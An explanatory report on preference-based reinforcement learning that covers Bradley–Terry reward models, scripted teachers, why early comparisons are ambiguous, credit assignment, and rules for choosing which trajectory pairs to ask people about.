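# Query ambiguity and credit assignment in preference-based reinforcement learning

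## How does an agent learn what people want from comparisons of its behaviour?

Preference-based reinforcement learning trains an agent, such as a robot's controller or a program that plays a video game, using people's judgements about which of two samples of its behaviour is better. Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which an agent improves by trial and error at collecting a numerical reward. A programmer normally writes the rule for giving the reward, but for many tasks nobody knows how to write it. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a robot that has to scramble an egg. The reward would have to be a function of the robot's sensor readings, and an agent trained on a simple approximation would often score well without doing what anybody wanted. Preference-based reinforcement learning relies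 instead on people being able to recognise the better of two attempts, even when they could not write down what makes it better.

### The vocabulary, with a robot arm and a button

Much of this research uses Meta-World, a benchmark of 50 simulated table-top tasks. In one of them, a robot arm must press a button. At each time step the agent receives a state, a description of the situation in numbers. *Meta-World+* (2025), a revised edition of the benchmark, specifies 39 numbers, including the position of the hand and how far the gripper is open. The agent responds with an action, which here consists of three numbers for where the hand should move and one for the gripper fingers. The policy is the rule that turns states into actions, in practice a neural network.

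A reward is a number attached to one step. *Residual Reward Models* (2025) describes a hand-written reward for button pressing that multiplies a term for the hand's closeness to the button by a term for how far the button has gone in. In the *CoRe* (2026) version of the task, a spring pushes the button back up, so an arm that taps the button and withdraws has not done the job. The sequence of states and actions over an attempt is a trajectory, and the sum of the rewards along it is the return. When algorithms train a policy, they usually count later rewards for slightly less, which is called discounting. Training aims to produce a policy with a high average return.

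A segment is a short stretch cut from a trajectory. *B-Pref* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2021), a benchmark for preference-based methods, uses 25-step segments for the button task.

Without the hand-written reward, the arm still moves and the computer still records its trajectories, but the only information about the goal comes from queries, in which a person watches two segments and picks the better one. People cannot supply the reward directly, because a deep reinforcement learning agent may need hundreds or thousands of hours of experience and someone would have to watch all of it. Instead, a second neural network, the reward model, learns from a modest number of answers to score each state and action, and these scores replace the missing reward.

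### From answers to step rewards

The reward model produces numbers and the person produces choices, so something has to connect the two. The usual connection is a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 for paired comparisons of any kind. Write $\sigma^1$ and $\sigma^2$ for the two segments and $\hat r(s_t,a_t)$ for the learned reward at step $t$. The Bradley–Terry model gives the probability that the person prefers the first segment as

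$$P(\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^2)=\frac{\exp \hat R(\sigma^1)}{\exp \hat R(\sigma^1)+\exp \hat R(\sigma^2)},\qquad \hat R(\sigma)=\sum_t \hat r(s_t,a_t).$$

Dividing the numerator and denominator by the numerator gives $1/(1+e^{-d})$, the logistic function of the difference $d=\hat R(\sigma^1)-\hat R(\sigma^2)$. If the reward model gives the first segment a return of 2 and the second a return of 1, then $d=1$ and the probability is $e^2/(e^2+e^1)\approx 0.73$. Equal returns give 0.5, and a difference of 4 gives 0.98. Christiano and colleagues compare this to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference between two players' ratings predicts who wins.

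Adding up the step rewards assumes that people don't care when in the clip the good part happens, and some researchers now doubt that people judge behaviour by summed reward at all. Summing is still the common choice, and *Enhancing VLM Reward Models Through Structure-Aware Fine-Tuning* (2026) presents it as the standard background.

To fit the reward model, an algorithm adjusts the network until the predicted probabilities agree with the recorded answers. Let $y=1$ mean that the person chose the first segment, $y=0$ that they chose the second, and $y=0.5$ that they called it a tie. The cross-entropy loss over the set $D$ of answered queries is

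$$L=-\sum_{(\sigma^1,\sigma^2,y)\in D}\Big[\,y\log P(\sigma^1\succ\sigma^2)+(1-y)\log P(\sigma^2\succ\sigma^1)\Big].$$

In the example, the loss on the query is $-\log 0.73\approx 0.31$ if the person chose the first segment and $-\log 0.27\approx 1.31$ if they chose the second, leaving a larger error for fitting to correct. The slope of the loss with respect to the gap $d$ is $P-y$. If the person chose the first segment, the slope is about −0.27, so fitting widens the gap a little more. The slope approaches zero as the prediction approaches certainty.

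The rest of this report uses the definition of $y$ given above, but other papers define it differently. *RENEW* (2026) uses 0 for the first segment and 1 for the second, *Balancing Multiple Objectives in Urban Traffic Control* (2026) uses 1 and 2, and Christiano and colleagues use a pair of weights, one for each segment. Combining a loss from one paper with a dataset from another without checking that their labels match can train the model to prefer the worse behaviour.

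Returns of 102 and 101 also give 0.73, since the formula uses only the difference between the returns. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical treatment of the subject, states the general result that pairwise answers identify only differences in reward. If two segments are of equal length, adding the same constant to every step reward doesn't change the predictions. Christiano and colleagues therefore shift and rescale the learned rewards to a mean of zero and a fixed spread before using them to train the policy.

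### The training loop of 2017

Systems learned from human rankings before 2017, but they worked with small problems or hand-designed features, and some asked people to compare entire trajectories. In 2017, Christiano and colleagues used short clips and deep networks instead. By their estimate, they collected about a hundred times as many comparisons as the closest earlier work, with less than ten times the human effort. Their procedure repeats the following steps.

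1. The agent acts. The current policy controls the robot or plays the game, and the computer stores the trajectories.
2. The program chooses pairs. It draws about ten times as many candidate pairs of segments as it needs and keeps those on which several reward models disagree most.
3. A person answers. They see two clips of one to two seconds and click left, right, "tie" or "can't tell". A tie enters the data as an even split, while the program discards a "can't tell".
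4. The reward model gets a new fit to all recent answers, with the cross-entropy loss above.
5. The policy improves. An ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts it to collect more of the predicted reward, and the improved policy goes back to step 1.

In the actual system, these steps run at the same time, each feeding the next. Step 4 also corrects for human error. Under the formula, a wrong click has almost no chance of happening when the gap is large, but people misclick at a roughly constant rate. Christiano and colleagues therefore assume that one answer in ten is a coin toss, which replaces $P$ with $0.9P+0.05$. The prediction in the example drops from 0.73 to 0.71. More usefully, no prediction can exceed 0.95, so one wrong click can add at most about 3.0 to the loss instead of an unlimited amount.

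The reward models in step 2 form an ensemble of networks with the same design, fitted to the same answers. Christiano and colleagues used three and gave each its own random resample of the data. The models' normalised average is the reward, and their spread is a rough measure of uncertainty. If the three models put the probability that the first segment is preferred at 0.72, 0.73 and 0.75, another answer will probably change little. Predictions of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.2 show that the existing answers do not settle which segment people prefer.

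The experiments covered two kinds of task, simulated robots in the physics simulator MuJoCo and old Atari video games.

| | Simulated robots | Atari games |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 8 | 7 |
| Human answers per task | 700 | 5,500 |
| Clip length | 1.5 seconds (15 to 60 steps) | 1.7 seconds (25 steps) |
| Answers about an untrained, random policy | a quarter | 500 |

The people who answered were mostly contractors, who had a one- or two-sentence description of the task and typically took three to five seconds per answer. On the robot tasks, 700 answers brought the agent close to what ordinary reinforcement learning achieved with the true reward. Results on Atari were more mixed. The agent learned a good deal in most games, but with human answers it never got past the first level of Qbert, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing to watch. The results with human answers come from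 a single run per task, so small differences between them mean little. After 900 queries and less than an hour of a person's time, a simulated one-legged robot also learned to do backflips, a behaviour for which nobody had a reward function. This result has no benchmark score, but it may be more persuasive than the others.

When the agent asks for comparisons matters as well as the formula it uses to learn from them. When Christiano and colleagues collected all the answers at the start of training, performance was poor. In Pong, one such agent learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, and repeated the same volley indefinitely. The early clips did not contain the situations that a better player gets into, so the reward model had no comparisons covering those situations when the policy reached them.

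Researchers later trained language models in much the same way. As the survey *Reinforcement Learning for Large Model* (2025) describes it, annotators compare pairs of outputs, and a Bradley–Terry reward model is trained on the comparisons. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the language model to raise the score the reward model gives its outputs, with a penalty for drifting too far from the original model.

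Recomputing old rewards whenever the reward model is refit became another standard component after 2017. The reward changes every time somebody answers a question, which complicates reinforcement learning. Christiano and colleagues dealt with this by choosing on-policy algorithms, which learn from what the current policy has just done and then discard it. Off-policy algorithms waste less experience because they keep past transitions (state, action, next state and reward) in a replay buffer and continue learning from them. But the stored rewards come from older versions of the reward model, so *PEBBLE* (Lee, Smith and Abbeel, 2021) recomputes them after every refit.

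### Scripted teachers

Most published experiments involve far fewer people than the description so far suggests, because they use a scripted teacher, a program that answers the queries in a person's place. The program sums a hand-written reward $r$, which the agent never sees, over each segment and returns $y=1$ if the first sum is larger and $y=0$ otherwise. Christiano and colleagues already ran such a program alongside their contractors.

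Researchers simulate answers using a hidden reward partly because collecting them from people takes so long. *B-Pref* lists budgets of 10,000 and 20,000 queries for the Meta-World tasks. At three to five seconds each, 10,000 answers would take a person between 8 and 14 hours, and the benchmark repeats each experiment ten times. The hidden reward also lets researchers evaluate the trained agent by measuring how much of that reward it collects, whereas they have no such measure for what a human contractor had in mind.

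*From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* (2026) continues this practice. It trains on a button-pressing task with a scripted teacher, and its human data for Meta-World are 200 pairs of 25-step segments from an earlier project.

Results with a script may not carry over to people, because the plain version of the script makes no errors from fatigue or misclicks. It can also distinguish a return of 0.031 from one of 0.030, which no human viewer could do from a clip. It compares summed rewards, as the Bradley–Terry reward model assumes people do, so a good result with it cannot show that people judge that way. In *B-Pref*, Lee and colleagues tried to make the test harder by building scripted teachers that answer wrongly one time in ten, choose at random with odds set by the returns, give more weight to the end of the clip, declare ties, or skip pairs in which neither segment is good.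 The two leading algorithms at the time coped with ties and skipped pairs but often did badly when some answers were wrong.

More recent evidence suggests that agents learn almost as well from people as from a scripted teacher on average, but the difference varies by dataset. *Video-Based Optimal Transport for Feedback-Efficient Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares the two on seven datasets and reports average scores of 78.6 with the script and 75.5 with people. Most of the gap comes from the two datasets with a simulated walker, and on one of these the score fell from 108.1 to 90.8.

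### Where the loop goes wrong

At the very start of training, the arm's policy is random and its hand twitches somewhere above the table. Step 2 of the loop cuts two segments from this motion and asks a person which is better, though neither comes near the button. Lee and colleagues remark in *PEBBLE* that such queries are probably difficult for people to judge. In the 2017 robot experiments, a quarter of the answers, 175 out of 700, concerned a policy of this kind. For one task, balancing a pendulum, contractors received written instructions to expect many ties and "can't tells". This problem is query ambiguity. It enters the loop when the pairs are chosen, and no method of fitting can recover information that the person did not have when they answered.

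The other problem arises at step 4 and would remain even if every answer were perfect. Suppose the arm has improved, and the person picks the one segment that shows it pressing the button. The person makes a single choice, but the reward model has to produce 50 numbers, one for each step of two 25-step segments. If the return for the chosen segment is 2, the model could have assigned a reward of 2 to the moment of contact and 0 to every other step, or 0.08 to every step, including those in which the hand drifted the wrong way. Both sum to 2, so they give the same probability and the same loss.

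Abdelkareem, Shehata and Karray (2024), in *Advances in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, list tracing a preference back to the states and actions behind it as a general challenge for the field. *Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) addresses this by discouraging step rewards that are very large or that change sharply from one moment to the next. This rules out some reward assignments but doesn't show which step the person cared about. Taranovic, Celik and colleagues (2026), in *PAWS*, trace the problem to the move from step 4 to step 5, where a reward model that learned to rank whole segments is used to score single actions. If the network gives every step a reward of 0.08, the arm gets as much credit for drifting as for pressing.

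## Why are comparisons often ambiguous early in training?

A query is ambiguous when the judge cannot reliably tell which of the two segments serves the task better. *Online Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Self-augmented Feedback from Large Language Model* (Tu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from the button-pressing task. The printed coordinates put the robot's hand about 0.36 from the button, in the simulator's units of length, at the start of the first segment and 0.39 at the end. In the second segment, the hand starts farther away, at 0.51, and moves in to 0.49. A judge who goes by the hand's position would choose the first segment, where the hand stays closer to the button, while one who goes by its direction of movement would choose the second. Neither hand touches anything in the ten steps shown, so the segments can't be ranked by whether the button was pressed.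 The judge, a language model, chose the second segment.

### What makes a pair hard to judge

That pair is hard to compare because both attempts fail and each is better on a different criterion. A pair can also be hard to compare simply because the two segments look nearly the same.

These causes behave differently as training goes on. Pairs in which both attempts fail are mostly a problem early on. Near-identical segments turn up at any stage, including the end, when every attempt presses the button in the same way. Conflicts between criteria can also last, since a robot that runs fast but stooped may never be plainly better or worse than one that walks slowly and upright. Researchers often remove such conflicts through instructions to the judges. In *S-EPOA*, Mu, Luan and colleagues (2024) told people judging a simulated two-legged walker to check first whether it was standing upright,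 and to use speed only as a tie-breaker. This makes the answers more consistent, but whoever writes the instructions decides in advance part of what the answers were supposed to reveal.

An ambiguous query is different from a labelling mistake, where one segment really is better and the judge clicks on the other. In *RIME*, Cheng, Xiong and colleagues (2024) study such mistakes by flipping correct answers at random. Their method discards answers to which the reward model assigns a very low probability, except the least probable, which it reverses. Neither step helps much with an ambiguous pair. If the reward model gives both segments the same return, it predicts 0.5 and the loss is 0.69 whichever answer the judge gave, so the loss doesn't show that the answer was arbitrary. Reversing the answer would only produce another arbitrary one.

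Reward ambiguity is a separate problem, in which many different reward functions fit the same answers equally well. It would remain even if every query were easy and every answer correct.

### How a poor policy leads to poor answers

The random movements of an untrained arm tend to cancel out, so the hand stays near its starting position and the computer records very few states near the button. Lee and colleagues note in *B-Pref* that queries made from such behaviour lack variety, and that a teacher can't convey much by answering them.

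Two segments of motion from early in training have nearly equal returns, so the answers are close to coin flips. If the reward model also predicts 0.5, the slope of the loss, $P-y$, is −0.5 after an answer in favour of the first segment and +0.5 after one in favour of the second. Over many similar pairs these slopes cancel, and the reward model learns nothing. Over a few dozen pairs they don't quite cancel, which is arguably worse, because the network then fits chance patterns in the answers. If the gripper happened to be open in most of the chosen clips, the model rewards an open gripper. The policy trains on that reward, the hand gets no closer to the button, and the next batch of queries is just as ambiguous.

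*RIME* provides some evidence for the final link, that a noisy reward model leads to a worse policy. Cheng and colleagues first trained two simulated robots, a walker and a four-legged one, to explore widely without any task reward. They then switched to a reward learned from answers of which 30% were wrong, and performance dropped sharply at the switch. They attribute the drop to the agent's estimates of future reward, which were now fitted to a biased reward model and guided the policy so badly that it lost what it had already learned. The wrong answers were random flips, though, so the experiment doesn't show how much damage ambiguous pairs do.

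Training can escape this loop, at least in easy tasks. Most of the robots in the 2017 experiments still learned, even though the early comparisons were between clips of a random policy. A random policy sometimes does something useful by accident, and if one clip in a pair shows this, the person can give a clear answer. Ambiguity probably wastes early queries more often than it stops learning altogether, but the waste matters when a person has to supply every answer.

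### How much one answer is worth

A simple calculation shows how large the waste can be. Suppose the true reward is either $r$ or $-r$, with equal prior probability. Let $\Delta$ be the first segment's return minus the second's under $r$. A person who follows the Bradley–Terry model picks the first segment with probability $p=1/(1+e^{-\Delta})$ if the true reward is $r$, and with probability $1-p$ if it is $-r$.

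Before the person answers, both answers are equally likely, which is one bit of uncertainty. Somebody who already knew the true reward would still be unsure of the answer by an amount $h(p)$, because the person's choices are partly random. The information gain, meaning the expected reduction in uncertainty about the reward from hearing the answer, is what is left after subtracting that randomness:

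$$I(\Delta)=1-h(p),\qquad h(p)=-p\log_2 p-(1-p)\log_2(1-p).$$

| Return difference $\Delta$ | Probability $p$ | Information in one answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.525 | 0.002 bits |
| 0.5 | 0.622 | 0.044 bits |
| 1 | 0.731 | 0.16 bits |
| 3 | 0.953 | 0.72 bits |

Since both rewards started out equally likely, the probability $p$ in the table is also how confident one should be in $r$ after the person picks the first segment. An answer at a difference of 0.1 raises that confidence from 50% to 52.5%, and an answer at a difference of 3 raises it to 95%. It would take at least 400 answers at a difference of 0.1 to match one at a difference of 3.

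When the difference in returns $\Delta$ is small, a comparison yields roughly $0.18\,\Delta^2$ bits of information. Halving the difference leaves a quarter of the information, so pairs with nearly equal returns yield very little. If the 175 answers about a random policy in the 2017 robot experiments had all concerned pairs with a difference of 0.1, together they would have provided less than a third of a bit.

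The calculation overstates the value of large differences because its only candidates, $r$ and $-r$, always disagree about which segment is better. If both candidates favoured the first segment by 3, the person would almost certainly choose it, and the answer would not help show which candidate was right. A large difference makes an answer reliable, but the answer is useful only if it was uncertain beforehand.

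### A language model in place of the scripted teacher

The term "query ambiguity" comes from an experiment in which Tu and colleagues tried replacing the scripted teacher with GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI language model. They ran the *PEBBLE* algorithm on the button-pressing task and used a program to convert each segment into a list of coordinates for the hand, the button and the target position. They asked the model whether the segments differed in achieving the goal, and then which one did better. In their main experiments, each run can use up to 2,000 queries, sent to the judge in batches of 20.

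The language model agreed with the scripted teacher 58.2% of the time on average, compared with 50% for random guessing, and the policy performed poorly throughout training. If the disagreements were random, each answer would provide only about 0.02 bits of information about the teacher's preference, a fiftieth of what a perfect answer would provide.

A low score like this could mean that the pairs were undecidable or that GPT-4o-mini is bad at reading coordinates. Two follow-up experiments help separate these explanations. In one, Tu and colleagues put every query twice, with the order of the segments reversed the second time, and kept the answer only if both replies picked the same segment. Agreement with the script rose to 64.8%, though the arm still did not learn the task. In the other, they also had the language model write improved trajectories, which were added to the reward model's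 training data. Agreement on the ordinary queries then rose to 72.3%. The judge and prompt were the same, but a better policy was now producing the behaviour being compared. This is the best evidence in the paper that the pairs themselves were part of the problem.

The judge model also contributed to the ambiguity. On a drawer-opening task, GPT-4o answered more accurately than the smaller GPT-4o-mini and also declared more ties. Adding a worked example to the prompt made little difference on the button task (71.8% against 72.3%), so the prompt's wording was probably not the cause.

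The scripted teacher is also an imperfect standard because it names a winner in every pair, however close. Some of the "wrong" answers therefore concern segments that no sensible person would choose between. Tu and colleagues mention this as a possible reason why even their best version agrees with the script only about 70% of the time. The 58.2% thus reflects a weak judge, hard pairs and arbitrary labels, and a stronger language model would likely score higher on the same queries.

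### People and close calls

*S-EPOA* reports a more direct test with human labellers. Mu and colleagues showed them pairs of 1.5-second clips (50 time steps each) and asked which clip did better at the task. For the cheetah, a simulated running robot, labellers were told that it should run as fast as possible. The researchers grouped the pairs by the difference in return under the hidden reward, collected 60 answers for each level of difference, and counted how often labellers chose the clip with the higher return. Labellers did so less often as the returns got closer together.

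The labellers were an unstated number of the paper's own authors. They knew the tasks well, so ordinary contractors would probably do worse. They also presumably knew what result to expect, which could have pushed their answers towards it. With only sixty answers per level, a measured rate near 50% could be off by about 13 percentage points either way, which is enough to blur the difference between neighbouring levels. The general trend is hard to doubt, since any two things get harder to compare as they become more alike.

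In *CLARIFY*, a follow-up by an overlapping group, Mu, Hu and colleagues (2025) repeated the test with an option to decline. They again did the labelling themselves, this time for turning a dial, hammering a nail and walking. As the return difference grew, they answered a larger share of the queries and more of their answers matched the hidden reward. In another part of the study, they were given queries about the walker that a standard method had selected by ensemble disagreement. They gave a preference for only 53% of these queries, and only 67% of those preferences matched the hidden reward, so people can still make many errors when they are allowed to decline.

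Both papers sort the pairs by return difference, and neither tracks human accuracy from the first batch of queries to the last. The claim that early pairs are especially hard for people is an inference from the human results on close pairs and the fact that random policies produce close pairs. It is reasonable, but a direct measurement would be easy to make and more convincing.

### What scripted teachers leave out

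These comparisons are rarely ambiguous for a scripted teacher, because one of the two returns is nearly always larger. In the example with $r$ and $-r$, its answer identifies the true reward with certainty for any difference above zero, so it provides a full bit of information. At a difference of 0.1, that is more than 500 times what the Bradley–Terry person provides. An algorithm can therefore learn quickly from queries about a twitching arm in a simulated experiment, then fail at the same stage with people. Conflicts between criteria don't arise either, because whoever wrote the hidden reward has already decided how to weigh speed against posture.

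*B-Pref* puts some of the difficulty back. All of its imperfect teachers are versions of one program, which draws its answer from a modified Bradley–Terry formula:

$$P(\sigma^1\succ\sigma^2)=\frac{\exp\big(\beta\sum_t\gamma^{H-t}r(s^1_t,a^1_t)\big)}{\exp\big(\beta\sum_t\gamma^{H-t}r(s^1_t,a^1_t)\big)+\exp\big(\beta\sum_t\gamma^{H-t}r(s^2_t,a^2_t)\big)}.$$

Here $r$ is the hidden reward and $H$ is the segment length. The constant $\beta$ sets how closely the teacher's answers follow the returns. When $\beta$ is zero, the teacher answers at random, and as $\beta$ approaches infinity, the teacher becomes the perfect scripted teacher. The factor $\gamma$ reduces the weight of earlier steps. Lee and colleagues vary one setting at a time.

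| Teacher | Rule | Kind of difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Stochastic | $\beta=1$ | Unreliable answers when returns are close |
| Equal | $y=0.5$ if the returns differ by less than a threshold | Nearly identical segments |
| Skip | No answer if even the better return is below a threshold | Both segments fail |
| Mistake | Reverses one answer in ten | Slips, as frequent on easy pairs as on hard ones |
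| Myopic | $\gamma=0.9$ | Too much weight on the end of the clip |

The first three rows correspond fairly well to query ambiguity. The mistake teacher models the other problem, accidental clicks on the wrong option. The myopic teacher is consistent but gives more weight to later steps, so the first step in a 25-step segment gets about 8% of the weight of the last. None of the five teachers has competing criteria, since each uses a single hidden reward. Lee and colleagues test each flaw separately, so no teacher in their results skips pairs in which both segments are poor and also guesses on close ones, as a tired person might.

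Mu and colleagues built a teacher for *S-EPOA* that makes errors only on close pairs. It compares the returns of the full trajectories that the two segments come from, and answers at random if they differ by less than a set fraction of the average return over the last ten trajectories. With the fraction at 0.3 and queries chosen by ensemble disagreement, the teacher was tested on four robot walking and running tasks. It could tell the two sides apart in only 24% to 36% of queries, depending on the task, and answered the rest at random.

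Even this teacher may understate how ambiguous early comparisons are. Its threshold depends on recent returns, so it shrinks when the policy is bad. A gap of 20 produces a random answer when recent trajectories earn 100 on average, but a gap of 0.4 is enough for a reliable answer when they earn 1. People don't get better at telling trajectories apart when the policy is worse, for example when both robots have fallen over.

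### Ties, skips and discards

When a judge cannot decide, the algorithm can record a tie, $y=0.5$, or the judge can skip the query, which adds no answer to the data. The algorithm can also discard an answer it has reason to distrust, for instance because the judge contradicted itself. The reward model is trained on ties but not on skipped or discarded pairs.

With $y=0.5$, the slope of the loss is $P-0.5$. Suppose the reward model currently gives the first segment a probability of 0.73. The slope is then 0.23, and fitting pulls the two returns together until the prediction reaches 0.5. Recording a tie therefore treats the two segments as equally good, which is right if the judge found them equal but can be badly wrong if the judge couldn't tell. For example, a judge who only looks for a pressed button might call two failed attempts equal, although the hand is just above the button in one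 and in the far corner of the table in the other. Recording that answer as a tie would train the reward model to give no credit for getting close, which is what the policy most needs to learn about at this stage. A skip would leave the question open for a later query.

A correct tie does carry information. It doesn't help choose between $r$ and $-r$, since a tie is equally likely under both, but it can help choose between other candidate rewards. Suppose one candidate puts the first segment ahead by 3, the other scores the two segments equally, and the judge calls a tie whenever the difference is below 1. A tie then rules out the first candidate, which provides one bit of information if the two candidates were equally likely beforehand.

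In *B-Pref*, Lee and colleagues got better results on the four-legged robot task from the equal and skipping teachers than from the perfect one. Apparently, a forced choice between two almost equal segments can be less useful than no choice, even when it is correct. With a budget of 2,000 queries on the same robot, the methods that picked the most uncertain pairs produced more ties than other ways of choosing queries, yet ended with higher returns. This doesn't prove that the ties helped, because the remaining queries may have been unusually informative, but it suggests that training can succeed despite many ties.

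Tu and colleagues came to the opposite conclusion about their language model. When its two replies to a query conflicted, they tried both keeping the pair with $y=0.5$ and discarding it. They report that discarding it made reward learning more efficient, but give no figures for this comparison. On the four tasks they examined, they discarded between 34% and 38% of pairs, whereas random guessing would be expected to produce conflicting replies on 50%.

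The two findings can be reconciled because they concern different kinds of tie. The equal teacher in *B-Pref* calculates both returns exactly and declares a tie only when they are close. The "ties" that Tu and colleagues rejected came from a judge giving inconsistent answers, which are poor evidence that two segments are equally good. Their prompt doesn't separate these cases, since it has a single reply for being unsure and for seeing no significant difference. The separate buttons for a tie and "can't tell" in the 2017 experiments still seem the better design for both people and language models, at least where the judge can be trusted to know which applies.

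Discarding "cannot compare" answers wastes labels that somebody has paid for, and a reward model fitted only to clear-cut pairs has little to stop it from exaggerating small differences. In *CLARIFY*, Mu and colleagues recover part of this loss. They leave these answers out of the reward model's training, as with an ordinary skip, but use them to train a second network that maps each segment to a point in an abstract space. Training moves two points closer together if the labeller could not separate the segments, and farther apart if the labeller could. The distance between two points then roughly predicts whether a person will be able to answer a new query about those segments.

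## Which pairs of trajectories are worth asking about?

A robot that has stored 1,000 segments can form 499,500 pairs from them, but a person may have time to answer only a few hundred queries. The simplest rule is to draw pairs at random, which works from the first query because it needs no reward model. More elaborate rules are worth using only if they do better than this. They usually score a random batch of candidate pairs and send the highest-scoring ones to the person.

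### Entropy, disagreement and information gain

Suppose an algorithm has fitted $M$ reward models to the answers so far. For a candidate pair, model $i$ gives a probability $p_i$ that the person prefers the first segment, and $\bar p$ is the average of these probabilities. Predictive entropy scores the pair by $h(\bar p)$, the uncertainty of the average in bits, where $h$ is the same function as before.

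Entropy is highest, at one bit, when $\bar p=0.5$, so the rule tends to avoid questions whose answers are nearly certain. The average can be 0.5 for two reasons. Half of the models may predict a probability near 1 that the first segment is preferred and the other half a probability near 0, in which case the answer will show which half is right. Or every model may predict 0.5 because it gives both segments the same return, as it might for two clips of an arm twitching far from the button. Entropy is one bit in both cases, so the rule can fill a batch with questions that nobody can answer.

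Ensemble disagreement, the rule in the 2017 training loop, avoids this by measuring how far the predictions spread around their average:

$$\text{disagreement}=\frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}(p_i-\bar p)^2.$$

Information gain compares two uncertainties instead:

$$I=h(\bar p)-\frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}h(p_i).$$

The first term is the algorithm's uncertainty about the answer, and the second is the part of that uncertainty due to randomness in people's choices. The earlier calculation with the rewards $r$ and $-r$ is a special case of this formula.

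The table below gives the three scores when half of the models make one prediction and half make the other.

| Predictions | Entropy | Disagreement | Information gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 1 bit | 0 | 0 bits |
| 0.95 and 0.05 | 1 bit | 0.20 | 0.71 bits |
| 0.4 and 0.6 | 1 bit | 0.01 | 0.03 bits |
| 0.79 and 0.99 | 0.50 bits | 0.01 | 0.09 bits |

Disagreement and information gain are both zero for the pair on which every model predicts 0.5. In the last two rows, the spread is the same, but the information gain is three times as large for 0.79 and 0.99. When the spread $s^2$ is small, the gain is roughly $0.72\,s^2/(\bar p(1-\bar p))$, so the same amount of disagreement yields more information when the models predict a fairly reliable answer.

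### Volume removal and easy questions

Volume removal is an older rule, which Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues introduced in 2017 for robots whose reward functions have only a few adjustable weights. The algorithm keeps a collection of candidate reward functions, each with a number for how plausible it is, and these numbers add up to 1. When the person answers, the algorithm multiplies each candidate's number by the probability that the candidate gave to that answer. If the person picks the first segment, the total falls from 1 to $\bar p$, so the answer removes $1-\bar p$. If they pick the second, it removes $\bar p$. The rule looks for the pair with the largest guaranteed removal,

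$$\min(\bar p,\;1-\bar p).$$

Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2020) objected in *Asking Easy Questions* that this score can favour two identical trajectories. Every candidate then gives each answer a probability of 0.5, so either answer halves every number and removes half of the total. No pair can score higher, because the two possible removals always add up to 1. But since every number has shrunk by the same factor, rescaling them to add up to 1 returns them to their previous values, and the algorithm has learned nothing. In this form the score depends only on $\bar p$, so it ranks pairs in the same order as entropy and has the same weakness.

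To address this, they used information gain, which favours questions that are easy for the person to answer. A pair scores well only if the algorithm can't predict the answer and the person can give it with confidence, so a pair of identical trajectories scores zero.

Information gain can also be misleading, because it uses the candidate reward models to estimate how easy a question is to answer. Early in training, two models may make confident and opposite predictions about a pair of fallen robots only because neither has been fitted to anything similar. The formula then gives the pair a high score, although a person would struggle to choose between two robots lying on the floor.

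### A comparison on one robot

In *B-Pref*, Lee and colleagues compared six rules for choosing pairs: random choice, disagreement among three reward models, the entropy of a single model's prediction, coverage, coverage combined with disagreement, and coverage combined with entropy. They tested each rule in ten runs on a simulated four-legged robot, using the *PEBBLE* algorithm with budgets of 1,000 and 2,000 queries, sent in batches of 100 and 200. Coverage does not use the reward model. It joins the states from both segments into one vector and picks pairs so that every candidate is close to a chosen one, which spreads the queries over different kinds of behaviour.

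The higher returns mentioned earlier came from two uncertainty rules, entropy and disagreement. Choosing pairs for coverage did no better than choosing at random, and it slowed the program down.

The good result for entropy is surprising because selecting by entropy tends to pick close pairs, but the judges were scripted teachers. Most of these give a correct answer or a correct tie however close the returns are, so close pairs are much less of a problem than they would be with a person. The comparison also covers only one robot, and Lee and colleagues conclude from all their experiments that the effect of such design choices depends on the task.

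They also varied the timing of queries. One schedule began with twice the usual number of queries per batch and reduced it over time, and another began with half and increased it. Neither made much difference in most tasks. The second schedule might still help people, since it moves queries away from the period when the robot performs worst. This test provides little evidence either way, because it used the perfect scripted teacher, which has no trouble with early pairs.

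### Information gain for neural networks

Estimating information gain requires a collection of plausible reward models, which takes a lot of computation or memory when the models are neural networks. An ensemble of five means training five networks, and five is a small sample for estimating uncertainty. The alternative is to maintain a probability distribution over one network's weights and draw as many reward models from it as needed. But a bell-shaped (Gaussian) distribution over $n$ weights requires a table of $n^2$ numbers to record how the weights vary together. In a network with two hidden layers of 64 units, the connections between those layers alone have 4,096 weights, which would require a table of almost 17 million entries.

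*Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (Zhou and Biyik, 2026) introduces PreferenceEKF, which makes this manageable by assuming that a good reward model can be found by moving the weights in only 200 directions.

1. It trains one network on a small set of answered queries and records how the weights change during training. A standard matrix calculation extracts the 200 main directions of change.
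2. It describes any reward model by a list $z$ of 200 numbers. The full weights are $\theta=Az+\theta_*$, where $\theta_*$ are the weights from step 1 and the matrix $A$ contains the directions. The table now has 40,000 entries.
3. It draws 100 reward models from the current distribution over $z$, uses them to compute the information gain of each candidate pair, and asks about the best one.
4. It updates the distribution with the new answer, using an extended Kalman filter. This is a method from engineering for tracking a changing quantity through noisy measurements, and here the quantity is $z$ and the measurement is the person's answer. The update uses only the latest answer, so the method doesn't have to retrain on the old ones.

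Zhou and Biyik gave each method 60 queries on 12 datasets of robot movement and maze navigation from D4RL, a collection of recorded trajectories. They scored each reward model by the probability it gave to the correct answers on unseen queries. Averaged over the tasks, PreferenceEKF matched or beat four other ways of representing uncertainty, including an ensemble of five networks, and it ran about five times as fast as the ensemble. It kept its lead when they limited it to five sampled models to match the ensemble's size.

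A secondary result from Zhou and Biyik matters more for the choice of rule. They repeated the experiment with entropy and disagreement in place of information gain. Only information gain did at least as well as random query selection under all five ways of representing uncertainty.

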